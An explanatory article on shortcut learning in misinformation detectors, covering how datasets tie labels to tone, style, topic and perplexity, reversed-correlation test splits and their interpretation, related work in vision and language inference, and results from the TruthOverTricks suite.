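# Shortcut learning in misinformation detectors, tested by changing how labels and surface features go together

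## What a shortcut is, and why an ordinary test set hides it

Misinformation detection is a kind of text classification that tries to tell false or misleading texts from truthful ones. A detector takes a text, such as a news article, headline or social media post, and labels it, usually as real or fake. Developers train the detector on labelled examples, then measure how often it correctly labels texts it was not trained on. In *Truth over Tricks*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) write each example as a text t with a label y, where y is 0 for real and 1 for fake. The detector is a function f with parameters θ, and its prediction is ŷ = f(t | θ). Training adjusts θ so that the predictions match the labels as often as possible.

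A misinformation detector may match a dataset's labels because it has learned something about truth, or because some other property of the texts, such as an angry tone, happens to go with the labels in that dataset. Researchers call the second case shortcut learning.

### The main kinds of detector

The simplest detectors count words. A logistic regression gives every word in the vocabulary a weight, adds up the weights of the words in a text and converts the sum into a probability that the text is fake, ignoring word order. In *Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets*, Zhou, Elfardy and colleagues (2021) run such a model on headlines alone and recommend it as a check for dataset bias. If it performs nearly as well as a sophisticated model, the dataset probably has a bias that both can exploit.

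A pretrained encoder, such as BERT, RoBERTa or DeBERTa, is a neural network already trained on a large amount of text. It turns a new text into a list of numbers that reflects each word in its context, and a small classifier maps those numbers to a label. Wan and colleagues train only the classifier, while other researchers also adjust the encoder.

Propagation-based detectors use data on who replied to a post and who reposted it, in what order and how fast. Many of them are graph neural networks, which compute over the links between users and posts. *FakeSpotter* (2026) describes these methods as more resistant to manipulation of the text. However, *A parameter-efficient three-branch architecture for multimodal misinformation detection with limited annotations* (2025) points out that they can flag a post only after people have begun to share it.

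Finally, a developer can ask a large language model whether a claim is true. *Unmasking Digital Falsehoods* (2025) lists the usual ways of asking: with no examples (zero-shot), with a few worked examples (few-shot), or with an instruction to reason step by step (chain-of-thought). *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026), a review, adds workflows that chain several prompts and verification steps. A zero-shot detector is not trained on the dataset at hand, so it has had no chance to learn shortcuts from that dataset's peculiarities.

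### How researchers score them

Accuracy is the share of items that the detector labels correctly. It can be misleadingly high when one class is rare. With nine real items for every fake one, a detector that always answers "real" is 90 percent accurate.

F1 guards against this. Precision P is the share of flagged items that are fake, and recall R is the share of fake items the detector flags. F1 = 2PR / (P + R), which is high only if both P and R are high. Macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores of the two classes.

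Average precision uses the detector's scores and needs no cut-off between real and fake. It ranks all items from most to least suspicious and averages the precision at each rank where a fake item appears.

Calibration is how closely a detector's confidence matches its accuracy. When a well-calibrated detector reports 80 percent confidence, it is right about 80 percent of the time. The expected calibration error is computed by grouping predictions by confidence, finding the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaging the gaps, with larger groups counting for more.

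### Shortcut learning

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard account of shortcuts. It sorts decision rules by which data they work on. Many rules fail even on the training data. Overfitted rules work on the training data but fail on new data of the same sort. A shortcut works on both and fails only when the data differ in some systematic way, while the intended solution still works on those data.

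In their toy example, stars always appear at the top right or bottom left of the picture, and moons at the top left or bottom right. One can separate stars from moons by shape, by position, or by counting white pixels, since the moons are smaller. All three rules fit the pictures, and nothing in the pictures shows that the experimenter intended the rule to be shape.

Now take two invented posts about the same spacecraft:

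- "An absolute DISGRACE! NASA threw away the Mars Climate Orbiter because one team worked in pounds and the other in newtons!"
- "The Mars Climate Orbiter returned to Earth in 1999 with a small collection of rock samples, the agency confirmed on Tuesday."

Suppose a detector is trained mostly on angry fake news and calm real news. The rule "angry means fake" would work well on that data, but it would misclassify an angry post that is true and a calm post that is false. Tone here is a surface indicator, a measurable property of a text that does not itself make the text true or false. The rule is a shortcut because it uses the indicator in place of evidence about truth, and it works only while the indicator and the label go together as they did in training. In such a dataset, angry fakes and calm real items are agreeing examples, and angry real items and calm fakes are conflicting examples.

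Researchers use the word "shortcut" in somewhat different ways. Wan and colleagues argue that a detector should not rely on emotion because emotion does not make a claim false. Geirhos and colleagues look at whether a rule still works when conditions change. These criteria can give different answers. If hoaxes were angrier than honest news everywhere and at all times, anger would still not cause falsehood, but a rule based on it would keep working and so would not be a shortcut in Geirhos and colleagues' sense. Publisher identity raises the same problem in practice. *Probing Spurious Correlations in Popular Event-Based Rumor Detection Benchmarks* (Wu and Hooi, 2022) treats a link between source and label as spurious when it results from merging several datasets, but accepts a publisher's style and past posts as fair evidence about its next post. Experiments can check only Geirhos and colleagues'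 criterion, because it predicts a failure under stated conditions.

Geirhos and colleagues give two reasons why a classifier might learn tone when the developer wants it to learn truth. Training requires only some feature that separates the classes in the data, and gives the classifier no separate definition of a fake. Once a simple feature predicts the labels well, the usual training objective also does little to favor learning others. Misinformation detection adds a third reason, because the text often doesn't contain enough information to judge whether a claim is true. *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation* (Thibault, Curtis and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "The senator said the earth is flat", which nobody can check without knowing which senator. For such claims, a detector with no access to outside evidence can only base its label on surface features.

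### Sentiment, style, topic and perplexity

Four surface indicators recur in the experiments. Each began as a recommended signal, and the reasons for recommending it were respectable.

Sentiment is how negative or positive a text's emotional tone is, as estimated by a separate classifier. It appeals to researchers because fake news is thought to work by provoking strong emotions. Some researchers have used readers' sentiment instead of the text's. *Leveraging Multi-Source Weak Social Supervision for Early Detection of Fake News* (2020) provisionally labels a story fake if the sentiment scores of the users reacting to it vary by more than a set threshold, on the grounds that fake stories divide opinion more.

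Wan and colleagues measure style narrowly, as whether a text is subjective or neutral. According to *FakeSpotter*, style-based detection assumes that misinformation has recognisable writing signatures. This is partly justified, because professional newsrooms do cultivate a neutral tone. But real content on social platforms also turns subjective to attract attention, and a forger can learn to write like a news agency.

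Topic is the subject area, such as politics, health or sport. Developers have added topic information to detectors to improve their scores, and there is no reason to expect false stories to be spread evenly across subjects. Zhou and colleagues remark that people have far more incentive to interfere with political news than with sports news, but a political subject does not usually make a report false.

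Perplexity measures how predictable a text is to a language model. For a text of N tokens (words or pieces of words) it is

PPL = exp( −(1/N) Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁) ),

where p is the probability that the model gives to each token after the ones before it. A low value means few surprises. Wan and colleagues compute it with GPT-2, an early and small language model. Researchers use perplexity to spot machine-written text, and it drew interest in this field because language models make convincing fakes cheap to produce. A machine can also write up a true story, though, and people were writing false ones long before it could.

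### How datasets come to pair labels with surface features

Reliable labels take experts a lot of time, and most of the trouble comes from attempts to save that time. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2024), in *Yesterday's News*, distinguish datasets by what the experts label: single claims, whole articles or whole publishers. Labelling publishers takes by far the least work, since one verdict covers thousands of articles. The NELA datasets collect articles from news outlets and take their labels from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates outlets. Zhou and colleagues found that an accurate *Daily Mail* report in these datasets, about the politician Roy Moore suing the comedian Sacha Baron Cohen, was labelled unreliable because the newspaper has a low rating. *Cross-lingual Transfer Learning for Fake News Detector in a Low-Resource Language* (2022) describes the same problem in datasets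 for less-resourced languages, where every article from a non-credible source is labelled fake. When labels are assigned this way, any habit of the publisher, even its typography, predicts the label.

Even when experts check individual articles, the real and fake items often come from different sources. Fact-checkers mostly pick out stories that look wrong, so a dataset built on their work has plenty of fakes and too few real items. According to Verhoeven and colleagues, dataset builders commonly make up the shortfall with articles from a handful of mainstream publishers. A detector then only has to tell those publishers from everyone else. The fact-checkers' choice of stories also affects the data. FakeNewsNet draws on fact-checking sites including GossipCop, which covers celebrity gossip, and Zhou and colleagues observe that most of the dataset's unreliable articles have click-bait headlines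 about celebrities. In FakeNewsAMT, volunteers made the fakes by editing genuine news, so the label also separates reporters' prose from that of the volunteers. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026) audits how such artefacts affect one widely used corpus.

In social media datasets, labels become tied to surface features because posts are collected by event. Wu and Hooi describe how researchers choose a newsworthy event, extract keywords from the claim about it, search for posts with those keywords and, in many datasets, give every post found the verdict on the event. The largest event in the Twitter15 dataset is the death of the actor Paul Walker. All 80 posts about it are labelled "true", and 78 contain his name, so "paul walker" almost perfectly predicts that label. The method also mislabels some posts. Snopes, a fact-checking site, had rated a claim about the downed airliner MH17 false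 because of a fabricated image. The keyword search then found a post linking to an authentic Reuters photograph, and that post was labelled "false" too.

The same problem affects propagation-based detectors. Twitter16 combines posts from several earlier collections to balance its classes, and all the posts from one collection are labeled "true" and spread unusually fast. A detector can therefore use the speed of spread as a proxy for the label.

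Similarly, Thibault and colleagues note that if researchers collect the fake items in one year and the real ones in another, the news events an item mentions reveal its label. They also point to TruthSeeker2023, a collection of tweets in which nearly every mention of a politician is labeled "false". Only the labels for mentions of Trump vary much.

### Why a random split cannot reveal the problem

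Developers usually test a detector by shuffling the dataset and splitting it into three parts. They train on the first part, use the second (the validation set) to choose among versions of the detector, and report the score on the third. Shuffling is meant to make the test fair, and it works well for detecting overfitting. But it also gives all three parts the same pairing of indicator and label.

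In a hypothetical set of 1,000 texts, half are fake, 90 percent of the fakes are angry, and 90 percent of the real texts are calm. Tone therefore agrees with the label in 900 texts and conflicts with it in 100. A random split into 600 training, 200 validation and 200 test texts puts about 180 agreeing and 20 conflicting texts in the test set, give or take four. The rule "angry means fake" gets the agreeing texts right and scores about 90 percent. A detector that assesses the claims and is right 85 percent of the time, whatever the tone, scores lower. The validation set has a similar mix, so a developer who picks the version with the best validation score will keep the shortcut and discard the detector that assesses the claims.

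Changing the metric does not expose the shortcut. In this example its F1 is 0.9 for each class, and if its confidence is always 90 percent, it is also perfectly calibrated. Cross-validation does not help either, because it only splits the same pool in different ways. A bigger dataset drawn from the same sources only makes the three parts more alike, and Geirhos and colleagues stress that large real-world datasets still contain many opportunities for shortcuts. Wu and Hooi add that keyword searches collect many copies of the same post, so a random split of Twitter15 or Twitter16 can put identical texts in the training and test sets.

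A researcher who suspected tone could score the 20 conflicting test items separately, and a detector using the shortcut would get all of them wrong. But the overall score gives no reason to check. Some test sets also have no conflicting items. If every article inherits its publisher's label, no publisher has articles with both labels. Telling the two detectors apart requires a test set that pairs tone and truth differently from the training set.

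## The logic of reversing a correlation between training and test

A researcher can draw training and test sets with different pairings of tone and truth from the same pool of texts, by controlling which combinations of tone and label go into each.

### Building the split

The label y is 1 for a fake, and the indicator e is correspondingly 1 for an angry text and 0 for a calm one. The joint distribution P(e, y) gives the frequency of each combination of e and y. Of the four combinations, called cells, two agree (e = y) and two conflict (e ≠ y).

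Suppose a pool of 1,000 texts has 250 in each cell, so that tone and label are unrelated in the pool as a whole. The researcher runs a sentiment classifier over every text to get e, sorts the texts into the four cells, and chooses two numbers. The agreement rate p is the share of training texts with e = y, and q is the same share in the test set. A high p with a low q gives a reversed-correlation split. Here is one with p = 0.9 and q = 0.1:

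| Cell | Pool | Test set | Training set | Control training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angry fake (agrees) | 250 | 10 | 180 | 100 |
| Calm real (agrees) | 250 | 10 | 180 | 100 |
| Calm fake (conflicts) | 250 | 90 | 20 | 100 |
| Angry real (conflicts) | 250 | 90 | 20 | 100 |
| Total | 1,000 | 200 | 400 | 400 |

The test set comes out of the pool first. Both training sets come from the remaining 800 texts, and they can overlap because they train separate detectors. A quarter of each training set can serve as a validation set with the same 90 percent agreement. Random mistakes by the sentiment classifier put some texts in the wrong cell, which makes the difference between agreeing and conflicting texts look smaller than it is.

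Half the texts in every set are fake, as are half the agreeing texts and half the conflicting ones. The share of fakes is the label prior, and a careless split can change it by accident. If the pool had 400 angry fakes and 100 calm real texts, a training set made of all the agreeing texts would be 80 percent fake. A detector might then learn to label unclear texts "fake" and lose accuracy on a balanced test for reasons unrelated to tone. For this reason, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, limit their theory to shifts between training and test that leave the share of each label unchanged. If a split has already changed the prior, the researcher can reweight the classes to a common prior when scoring.

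Splitting by cells leaves less data to train on, which usually makes a detector worse. The conflicting texts may also be harder to judge, for instance if forgers who write calmly take more care over their stories. To account for both problems, the researcher trains another detector on a control set, a random sample of the same size, and scores it on the same test set, as Wan and colleagues do when they apply the design to misinformation datasets. In the example, 60 percent of a purely random sample would be agreeing texts, because many of the conflicting texts are already in the test set. The control set in the table therefore has 100 texts from each cell.

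The pool described earlier, with 900 agreeing texts and 100 conflicting ones, is much harder to work with, because a stronger pairing leaves fewer conflicting texts with which to expose it. A random sample from this pool would also be about 90 percent agreeing, so it could not serve as a control. A test set of 40 texts at q = 0.1 uses 36 conflicting texts, and the remaining 64 are enough for a training set of 640 at p = 0.9. Doubling the test set to 80 reduces the training set to 280.

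When p = 1 and q = 0, the reversal is full because the training set has only agreeing texts and the test set has only conflicting ones. The split in the table is a partial reversal. In an uncorrelated test set, q = 0.5 and tone does not predict the label, so the rule "angry means fake" scores 50 percent.

### Reading the scores

Let A_agree be the detector's accuracy on the agreeing test texts and A_conflict its accuracy on the conflicting ones. A share q of the test texts agree, so

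accuracy = q × A_agree + (1 − q) × A_conflict.

If only the mix of cells changes, A_agree and A_conflict stay the same, and accuracy is a straight line in q with slope A_agree − A_conflict. Any test set with enough texts in all four cells therefore gives the accuracy for every value of q, including the training mix. In practice, a reversed test set still helps because it makes the failure visible in the overall accuracy and has more conflicting texts, so it measures A_conflict more precisely. The standard error of A_conflict can reach 11 percentage points with 20 conflicting texts but stays below 4 with 180.

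The reversed score alone doesn't show whether a detector relies on tone. For example, two detectors could both score 60 percent at q = 0.1. If the first is right on 60 percent of the texts in every cell, it is simply weak. If the second is right on 96 percent of the agreeing texts and 56 percent of the conflicting ones (0.1 × 96 + 0.9 × 56 = 60), it depends heavily on tone. The gap in accuracy between agreeing and conflicting texts is 0 points for the first detector and 40 for the second.

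A general bias toward one answer also does not affect the gap. A detector that labels every text fake is right on half the agreeing texts and half the conflicting ones, so its gap is zero. This is true only because half the texts in each group are fake, which is another reason to keep the prior fixed.

A gap can have other causes, mainly that the conflicting texts are harder to classify. The control's gap on the same test set measures that difference in difficulty, so only the amount by which the detector's gap exceeds the control's counts as reliance on the pairing. Even then, the detector may not be relying on tone itself. If the angry texts are mostly about politics, reversing tone also reverses topic, and either could cause the excess.

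An accuracy far below 50 percent on a balanced test is evidence that a detector has learned a shortcut. A detector that has learned nothing can only guess, and guesses are right about half the time. If a detector scores 10 percent, inverting all its predictions would give 90 percent, so it must have learned a relation that held in training and is reversed in the test. The test also has to be large enough to rule out chance. Guessing on 200 texts gives a score between about 43 and 57 percent nineteen times in twenty, but on 20 texts the range is roughly 30 to 70 percent, so a score of 35 percent on 20 texts is only weak evidence of a shortcut.

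### When the shortcut is the best rule

A detector can follow a shortcut even if nothing went wrong in its training. In the split with p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, suppose that tone and content are the only signals of a text's label, and that content alone gives the right label 75 percent of the time. Suppose too that tone and content are independent given the label, so the content signal is wrong equally often for angry and calm fakes, and equally often for angry and calm real texts.

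Under these assumptions the evidence from the two signals adds up on the scale of log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds of "fake" against "real":

log-odds = ± ln(0.9 / 0.1) ± ln(0.75 / 0.25) = ± ln 9 ± ln 3,

with a plus for a signal that points to "fake" and a minus for one that points to "real". Since ln 9 is about 2.20 and ln 3 about 1.10, tone wins whenever the two disagree, and in training it is right in three out of four such cases. The most accurate rule for the training distribution therefore always gives the answer that tone suggests. It scores 90 percent in validation and 10 percent in the test.

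Content still affects this detector's confidence. When content and the surface feature point to the same label, the odds are 27 to 1 and the detector's confidence is 96 percent. When they disagree, its confidence is 75 percent. Both figures match its accuracy in validation. In the reversed test, the detector is right on 25 percent of the texts where it is 96 percent confident, and on about 4 percent of those where it is 75 percent confident.

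If content is right 95 percent of the time, its weight is ln 19, about 2.94, which exceeds tone's weight of ln 9. The best rule then follows content whenever the two disagree and scores 95 percent in both validation and test. In general, the best rule switches from tone to content once content is right more often than p. Tone still affects this detector's confidence, which is 68 percent when the signals disagree and over 99 percent when they agree, but the accuracy gap is zero and does not reveal this effect.

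Real texts are more complicated than this example, since content determines the label in some and doesn't help in others, and it is rarely independent of tone. But the example shows that a detector whose accuracy falls from 90 to 10 percent can have learned exactly what the training objective rewarded.

### What the training set leaves undecided

When p = 1, every training text has e = y, so a rule that reads tone and a rule that assesses truth both label every text correctly. Any training objective based only on those answers and the labels therefore scores the two rules equally. They also do equally well on a validation set drawn from the same data. The same problem occurs with Geirhos and colleagues' pictures of stars and moons, where position and shape predict the label equally well.

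When both rules fit the training data, which one the detector learns depends on factors such as its architecture, its pretraining and how easily it can compute each feature. A collapse in performance on the reversed test shows that the detector learns the shortcut in this situation. It does not show that the detector failed to use available evidence, because the training set held no evidence against the shortcut. A person who knew only the texts and labels could not have ruled out tone as the basis for the labels either.

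When p is below 1, some training texts conflict with the shortcut. In the example, 40 of 400 do, so the shortcut alone gives the right label for 90 percent of them. Whether a collapse reflects a flaw in the learning method depends on how accurate a detector can be from content alone, which can be estimated by training a control on balanced cells. If the control scores 75 percent, a detector that collapses has relied on the stronger signal in its training data. If the control scores 95 percent, the detector has relied on the shortcut even though content was the better predictor.

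### Earlier uses in vision and language inference

Researchers in other fields had already built such tests. In visual question answering, where a program answers questions about pictures, several studies had found programs that relied on the wording of the question, answering "white" to most questions beginning "what color is". Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017), in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, grouped the questions in existing datasets by opening words and correct answer, then put each whole group in either the training set or the test set. In one of the resulting datasets, the most common answer to "what sport" questions is "tennis" in the training set and "skiing" in the test set.

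Every existing model tested did much worse on the new splits, called VQA-CP for "changing priors". The accuracy of Stacked Attention Networks, a widely used model, fell from 55.9 to 26.9 percent. It had narrowly beaten another model, Neural Module Networks, on the original split but lost to it on the new one. Each model's two scores come from different training and test questions, with no matched control, so some of the drop may have causes other than the changed priors.

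McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built a new test set and left the training data unchanged. They studied natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis). They suspected that models predict that a premise implies any hypothesis made up of its words, so that "The doctors visited the lawyer" would imply "The lawyer visited the doctors". In MNLI, a large training set for the task, they counted 2,158 pairs that fit this rule and 261 that break it, which makes p about 0.89. Of the exceptions, 133 teach a model little because the premise contains a negation and the hypothesis does not, so the model could handle them with another shortcut.

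Their test set, HANS, has 30,000 sentence pairs made from templates, covering this rule and two narrower versions of it. The rule gives the right answer for half the pairs and the wrong answer for the rest. All four models they tested scored nearly 100 percent where the rule works and mostly below 10 percent where it fails. These two scores average close to 50 percent, which looks like guessing. Only the separate scores show that the models consistently apply a wrong rule. HANS fills just two of the four cells, because the words of the hypothesis always appear in the premise. A model that always answered "entailment" would get the same result, but the four models score too high on ordinary MNLI test data to be doing that.

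McCoy and colleagues also asked whether the architecture or the training data caused the models' failures. A model that takes the grammatical structure of each sentence as input did better on some pairs than other models trained on the same data, so MNLI must contain some evidence against the shortcuts. BERT scored 0 percent on pairs that swap subject and object, although an earlier study had found that it handles grammar that requires distinguishing them. Adding HANS-like examples to the training set made the failures less severe. They concluded that the training data provide too little evidence against the shortcuts.

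Colored MNIST is the closest match to the worked example. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) made it from a standard collection of handwritten digits in *Invariant Risk Minimization*. The label marks whether the digit is below five, but they flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so the digit's shape predicts the label correctly only 75 percent of the time. They then colored each image red or green. Color agrees with the label in 80 percent of the images in one training set, 90 percent in another and 10 percent in the test set. A network trained in the usual way scored 87.4 percent in training and 17.1 percent in the test. A rule that used only color would score 85 percent in training and 10 percent in the test. The same kind of network trained on gray images, where it could use only shape, scored about 73 percent in both.

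Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, used an uncorrelated test. They built their dataset, Waterbirds, by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. In the training set, 95 percent of waterbirds appear over water and 95 percent of landbirds over land. In the validation and test sets, each type of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds. The researchers balanced these sets to get enough birds in the rare combinations to measure accuracy there. To compute overall accuracy, they weighted the four combinations of bird and background by their training proportions, in effect using the accuracy identity to recover the ordinary score from a balanced test.

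A standard network scored 97.3 percent by that measure, but its worst-group accuracy, the accuracy in its worst cell, was 60.0 percent. Worst-group accuracy complements the gap, which averages the two conflicting cells and can hide a failure confined to one of them. The same network had classified every training image correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land. A network that fits the conflicting examples in its training set may therefore have memorized them, and may not handle new ones.

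### When developers know the test is reversed

A reversed test is a poor target for developers who know how it was made. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (Teney, Kafle and colleagues, 2020) examined published methods for VQA-CP and found that most exploited its construction. Answer frequencies in the test are roughly the inverse of those in training, so a method can do well by favoring answers that were rare in training.

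To demonstrate this, they wrote a program that never looks at the picture. For each type of question it guesses at random, and the rarer an answer was in training, the more often it guesses it. It scored 83 percent on yes/no questions, more than any published method they compared. When it guessed in proportion to the training frequencies instead, it scored 26 percent. But on questions held out from the training set, inverted guessing scored 55 percent and ordinary guessing scored 70 percent.

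Two common practices had hidden the problem. VQA-CP has no official validation set, so most researchers had tuned their methods on the test set. They had also checked that a method still worked on ordinary data by retraining it on the original dataset, where the answers are more balanced. Because of the retraining, this check measured a different model from the one that did well on VQA-CP.

The equivalent trick for a misinformation detector is the rule "calm means fake". It scores 90 percent at q = 0.1 without assessing any claims, but only 10 percent in validation, and its gap is −100 points. A high reversed score is therefore not enough to show that a remedy works. A successful remedy should also bring the gap close to zero while keeping accuracy high in both agreeing and conflicting texts.

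This objection applies more to evaluating fixes than to diagnosing shortcuts. If a researcher trains an ordinary detector without making use of the planned reversal, and its accuracy collapses on the reversed data, nobody has exploited the test. The danger arises when someone uses the reversal to develop a fix and then reports the fix's success on that same reversal. Teney and colleagues recommend scoring the same trained model on both the shifted test and held-out data that resemble the training set. They also recommend that future benchmarks include several kinds of shift at several strengths.

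Choosing between versions of a remedy is still difficult, because a validation set that resembles the training data favors the shortcut, and one that resembles the test data reveals the shift in advance. Developers could tune a remedy on one shift, such as a change in tone, and test it on another they have not seen, such as a change in topic or publisher. Sagawa and colleagues tuned on a validation set with balanced backgrounds, and acknowledge that tuning would probably be harder with a skewed one.

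Veitch and colleagues varied the strength of the shift in an experiment on Amazon reviews. Their indicator was sentiment, taken from the star rating, and in one version the label was whether readers found the review helpful. They trained BERT on reviews in which sentiment and label agreed 30 percent of the time, then tested it at a range of agreement rates. With the coding reversed, this corresponds to p = 0.7 in training and q as low as 0.2 in the test. Accuracy fell steeply as the test rate moved away from the training rate, and at the rate furthest from training the helpfulness classifier did worse than chance. The researchers set the agreement rates by using different cut-offs for "helpful" in positive and negative reviews, so the labels changed along with the mix of texts.

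A remedy that does well on one reversal may still fail on another. On Colored MNIST, Arjovsky and colleagues' training method scored 66.9 percent in the test, far above the standard network's 17.1 percent. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) describes further experiments on the same task, and the method's failures were more evident in those where color was the stable feature instead of the digit.

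### What makes a correlation spurious

The construction so far assumes that tone should not count as evidence. Researchers disagree about what would justify that assumption.

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) take the broadest view in *Competency Problems*, arguing that in tasks that require understanding language, no single feature should carry information about the label. For every feature xᵢ, such as the presence of a word, p(y | xᵢ) should be the same for each label. Any correlation between a single word and the label is then spurious. For example, "amazing" appears mostly in favorable film reviews, but a competent reader knows that it can be sarcastic or follow a "not", and considers the context.

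They also model how such correlations get into a dataset. Suppose a feature is equally common with both labels, but the data collector rejects examples that pair it with one of the labels, with probability r. Among the remaining examples with the feature, the share with the other label rises from one half to 1 / (2 − r). For 90 percent of the angry texts to be fake, the collector would have to reject eight out of nine angry real texts. Collecting more data in the same way doesn't help, because the share stays at 90 percent and only the uncertainty around it shrinks.

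Models can learn weak correlations too. Gardner and colleagues looked in SNLI, another dataset for language inference, for words whose link to a label is statistically clear, even if small, and found ordinary words such as "for" and "to". When they gave a trained model these words one at a time, it assigned the associated label 8 to 15 percentage points more probability, on average, than it did for words with little statistical evidence of a link.

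Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replies that these correlations are not all alike. Suppose reviewers tend to like pizza, so that both "pizza" and "amazing" appear more often in positive reviews. It is easy to imagine reviewers who dislike pizza, but hardly any who would use "amazing" as an insult. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" usually doesn't change the sentiment, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it.

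In Eisenstein's toy model, α measures how strongly pizza goes with praise and sushi with complaint, on a scale from −1 to 1. Those two combinations each have probability (1 + α)/4, and the other two each have probability (1 − α)/4. These are the same four cells as in a reversed-correlation split, with α = 2p − 1. Moving from p = 0.9 to q = 0.1 changes α from 0.8 to −0.8. Eisenstein expects α to change sign between real settings because the foods people praise vary more than the meanings of words.

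A feature can also matter without predicting the label by itself. If half of the positive and half of the negative reviews contain a negation, neither "not" nor "delicious" is informative alone, yet changing either one can reverse the sentiment. Features are uninformative alone only when the data are exactly balanced, which real data almost never are, so nearly every feature would be suspect by Gardner and colleagues' criterion. Eisenstein concludes that identifying the harmful correlations takes knowledge of the subject.

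Veitch and colleagues define a property that a detector should have, counterfactual invariance. Let X(z) be the text as it would have been if the indicator had the value z and all else had stayed the same. A detector f is invariant to the indicator if f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for any values z and z′. If the indicator is tone, for example, making an angry text calm without changing its claims should not change the prediction.

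Ordinary data doesn't show both an angry and a calm version of the same text, so invariance can only be checked through the patterns an invariant detector would produce, which depend on how label and text are related. If the label shapes the text, as when an author sets out to deceive, an invariant detector's predictions don't depend on tone among texts with the same label. It catches angry and calm fakes at the same rate, and clears angry and calm real texts at the same rate. With balanced labels, this makes the accuracy gap zero. If instead the text determines the label, as when annotators judge what they read, and some outside factor links tone to the label, an invariant detector flags angry and calm texts equally often overall. These two conditions are generally incompatible, so invariance does not always imply a zero gap. A detector can also meet the relevant condition without being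 invariant.

Sentiment is a difficult case for all of these definitions because anger may be a weak but real sign of deceit. Gardner and colleagues would call its correlation with the label spurious in a test of understanding, though they accept that such a feature is useful if the only aim is accurate classification. Counterfactual invariance also rules out using anger, but Veitch and colleagues show that an invariant detector may discard information that would help in every setting. They leave it to the analyst to decide which correlations are spurious. Their two causal diagrams also omit the possibility that deceit itself produces the angry tone, which would make anger a genuine sign.

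Suppose that 60 percent of fakes and 40 percent of real texts are angry everywhere in the field (q = 0.6). The correct weight for tone is then ln 1.5, about 0.41. A detector trained at p = 0.9 gives it ln 9, more than five times as much. If content is right 75 percent of the time, this detector follows tone and, by the accuracy identity, scores 60 percent in the field, while a detector that ignored tone would score 75 percent. The reversed test correctly exposes the excessive weight on tone, but the detector's score of 10 percent on that test does not predict its accuracy in use.

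## Re-splitting existing datasets by sentiment, style, topic and perplexity

Wan and colleagues built reversed-correlation splits of 16 misinformation datasets as half of a test suite called TruthOverTricks. They call this half "intrinsic shortcut induction" because it only regroups existing texts. In the other half, a language model rewrites the texts. They presented the study at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS 2025, but the numbers below come from the June 2025 preprint.

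### The datasets and the four indicators

Fourteen of the datasets were already in use. Pheme, Twitter15 and Twitter16 contain tweets about news events, AntiVax tweets about Covid vaccines, and COCO tweets about Covid conspiracy theories. Gossipcop, Tianchi and two collections from the data-sharing site Kaggle (Kaggle1 and Kaggle2) contain longer articles. Wan and colleagues took at most 1,000 texts from each dataset and tried to balance the labels. Twelve of the 16 samples have equal numbers of fake and real texts. The least balanced, Politifact, has 252 fake and 116 real texts.

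The other two datasets, NQ-Misinfo and Streaming-Misinfo, are meant to exclude the emotions and attitudes that human authors put into their texts. For each question in two collections of questions with known answers, the language model Llama 3 generated a short, plausible wrong answer. Grammar rules then turned each question and answer into a statement, and a second model corrected the grammar. One true statement is "The last time anyone was on the moon was in December 1972." The false statements have the same form, so telling them from the true ones should require factual knowledge. Each dataset has 500 true and 500 false statements, with an average length of 11 or 12 words.

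Detectors did poorly on both datasets. With an ordinary random split, DeBERTa scored 66.0 percent on NQ-Misinfo and 61.5 percent on Streaming-Misinfo, compared with 93.0 percent on AntiVax. BERT scored 58.5, 54.5 and 90.5 percent, respectively. Even the scores on the two low-scoring datasets may partly reflect a surface feature, because a language model wrote all the wrong answers and none of the right ones.

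Each indicator has two values:

| Indicator | Measured with | e = 0 | e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Five-class classifier | Negative, very negative | Positive, very positive |
| Style | Two-class classifier | Subjective | Neutral |
| Topic | Eight-class classifier | Sports, arts and entertainment, business, health | Lifestyle, science and technology, politics, crime |
| Perplexity | GPT-2 | Upper half of the texts | Lower half of the texts |

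The sentiment splits exclude neutral texts, which removes 594 of Pheme's 1,000. The topic groups are simply the first four and last four subjects on the classifier's list, so politics and crime share one value of the indicator even if a detector treats them very differently.

The training and validation sets come from the two cells where e = y, and the test set comes from the two where e ≠ y. Since y = 1 means fake, the sentiment split trains a detector on negative real texts and positive fakes, then tests it on positive real texts and negative fakes. The example in the paper's main text is the opposite, with negative fakes in the training set. The split can be made in either direction, but Wan and colleagues tried only one direction for each indicator. In their experiments with rewritten texts, they averaged over both.

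They also trained a matched control for each comparison. The training sets are small, ranging from 28 texts for Politifact split by sentiment to 518 for Kaggle1 split by perplexity.

### Results for DeBERTa

Sixteen datasets and four indicators give 64 comparisons. In one of them, RumourEval by sentiment, the control got every text wrong, so there was nothing to lose. In the other 63, DeBERTa scored lower than its control 47 times, the same nine times and higher seven times. The results vary widely:

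| Dataset and indicator | Test texts | Control (%) | Reversed split (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pheme, sentiment | 29 | 89.7 | 31.0 |
| Gossipcop, perplexity | 43 | 79.1 | 25.6 |
| Tianchi, topic | 57 | 80.7 | 35.1 |
| Streaming-Misinfo, style | 92 | 97.8 | 14.1 |
| Kaggle1, style | 63 | 98.4 | 98.4 |
| Kaggle2, topic | 77 | 98.7 | 98.7 |
| MultiLingual, style | 27 | 63.0 | 92.6 |
| Streaming-Misinfo, topic | 45 | 48.9 | 71.1 |

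None of the four reversals lowered DeBERTa's score on Kaggle2 by more than one test text. It scored 99.0 percent with an ordinary split, so it had some other signal that was nearly always right. That signal could be evidence about truth or a different surface feature, because each split reverses only one indicator and whatever correlates with it.

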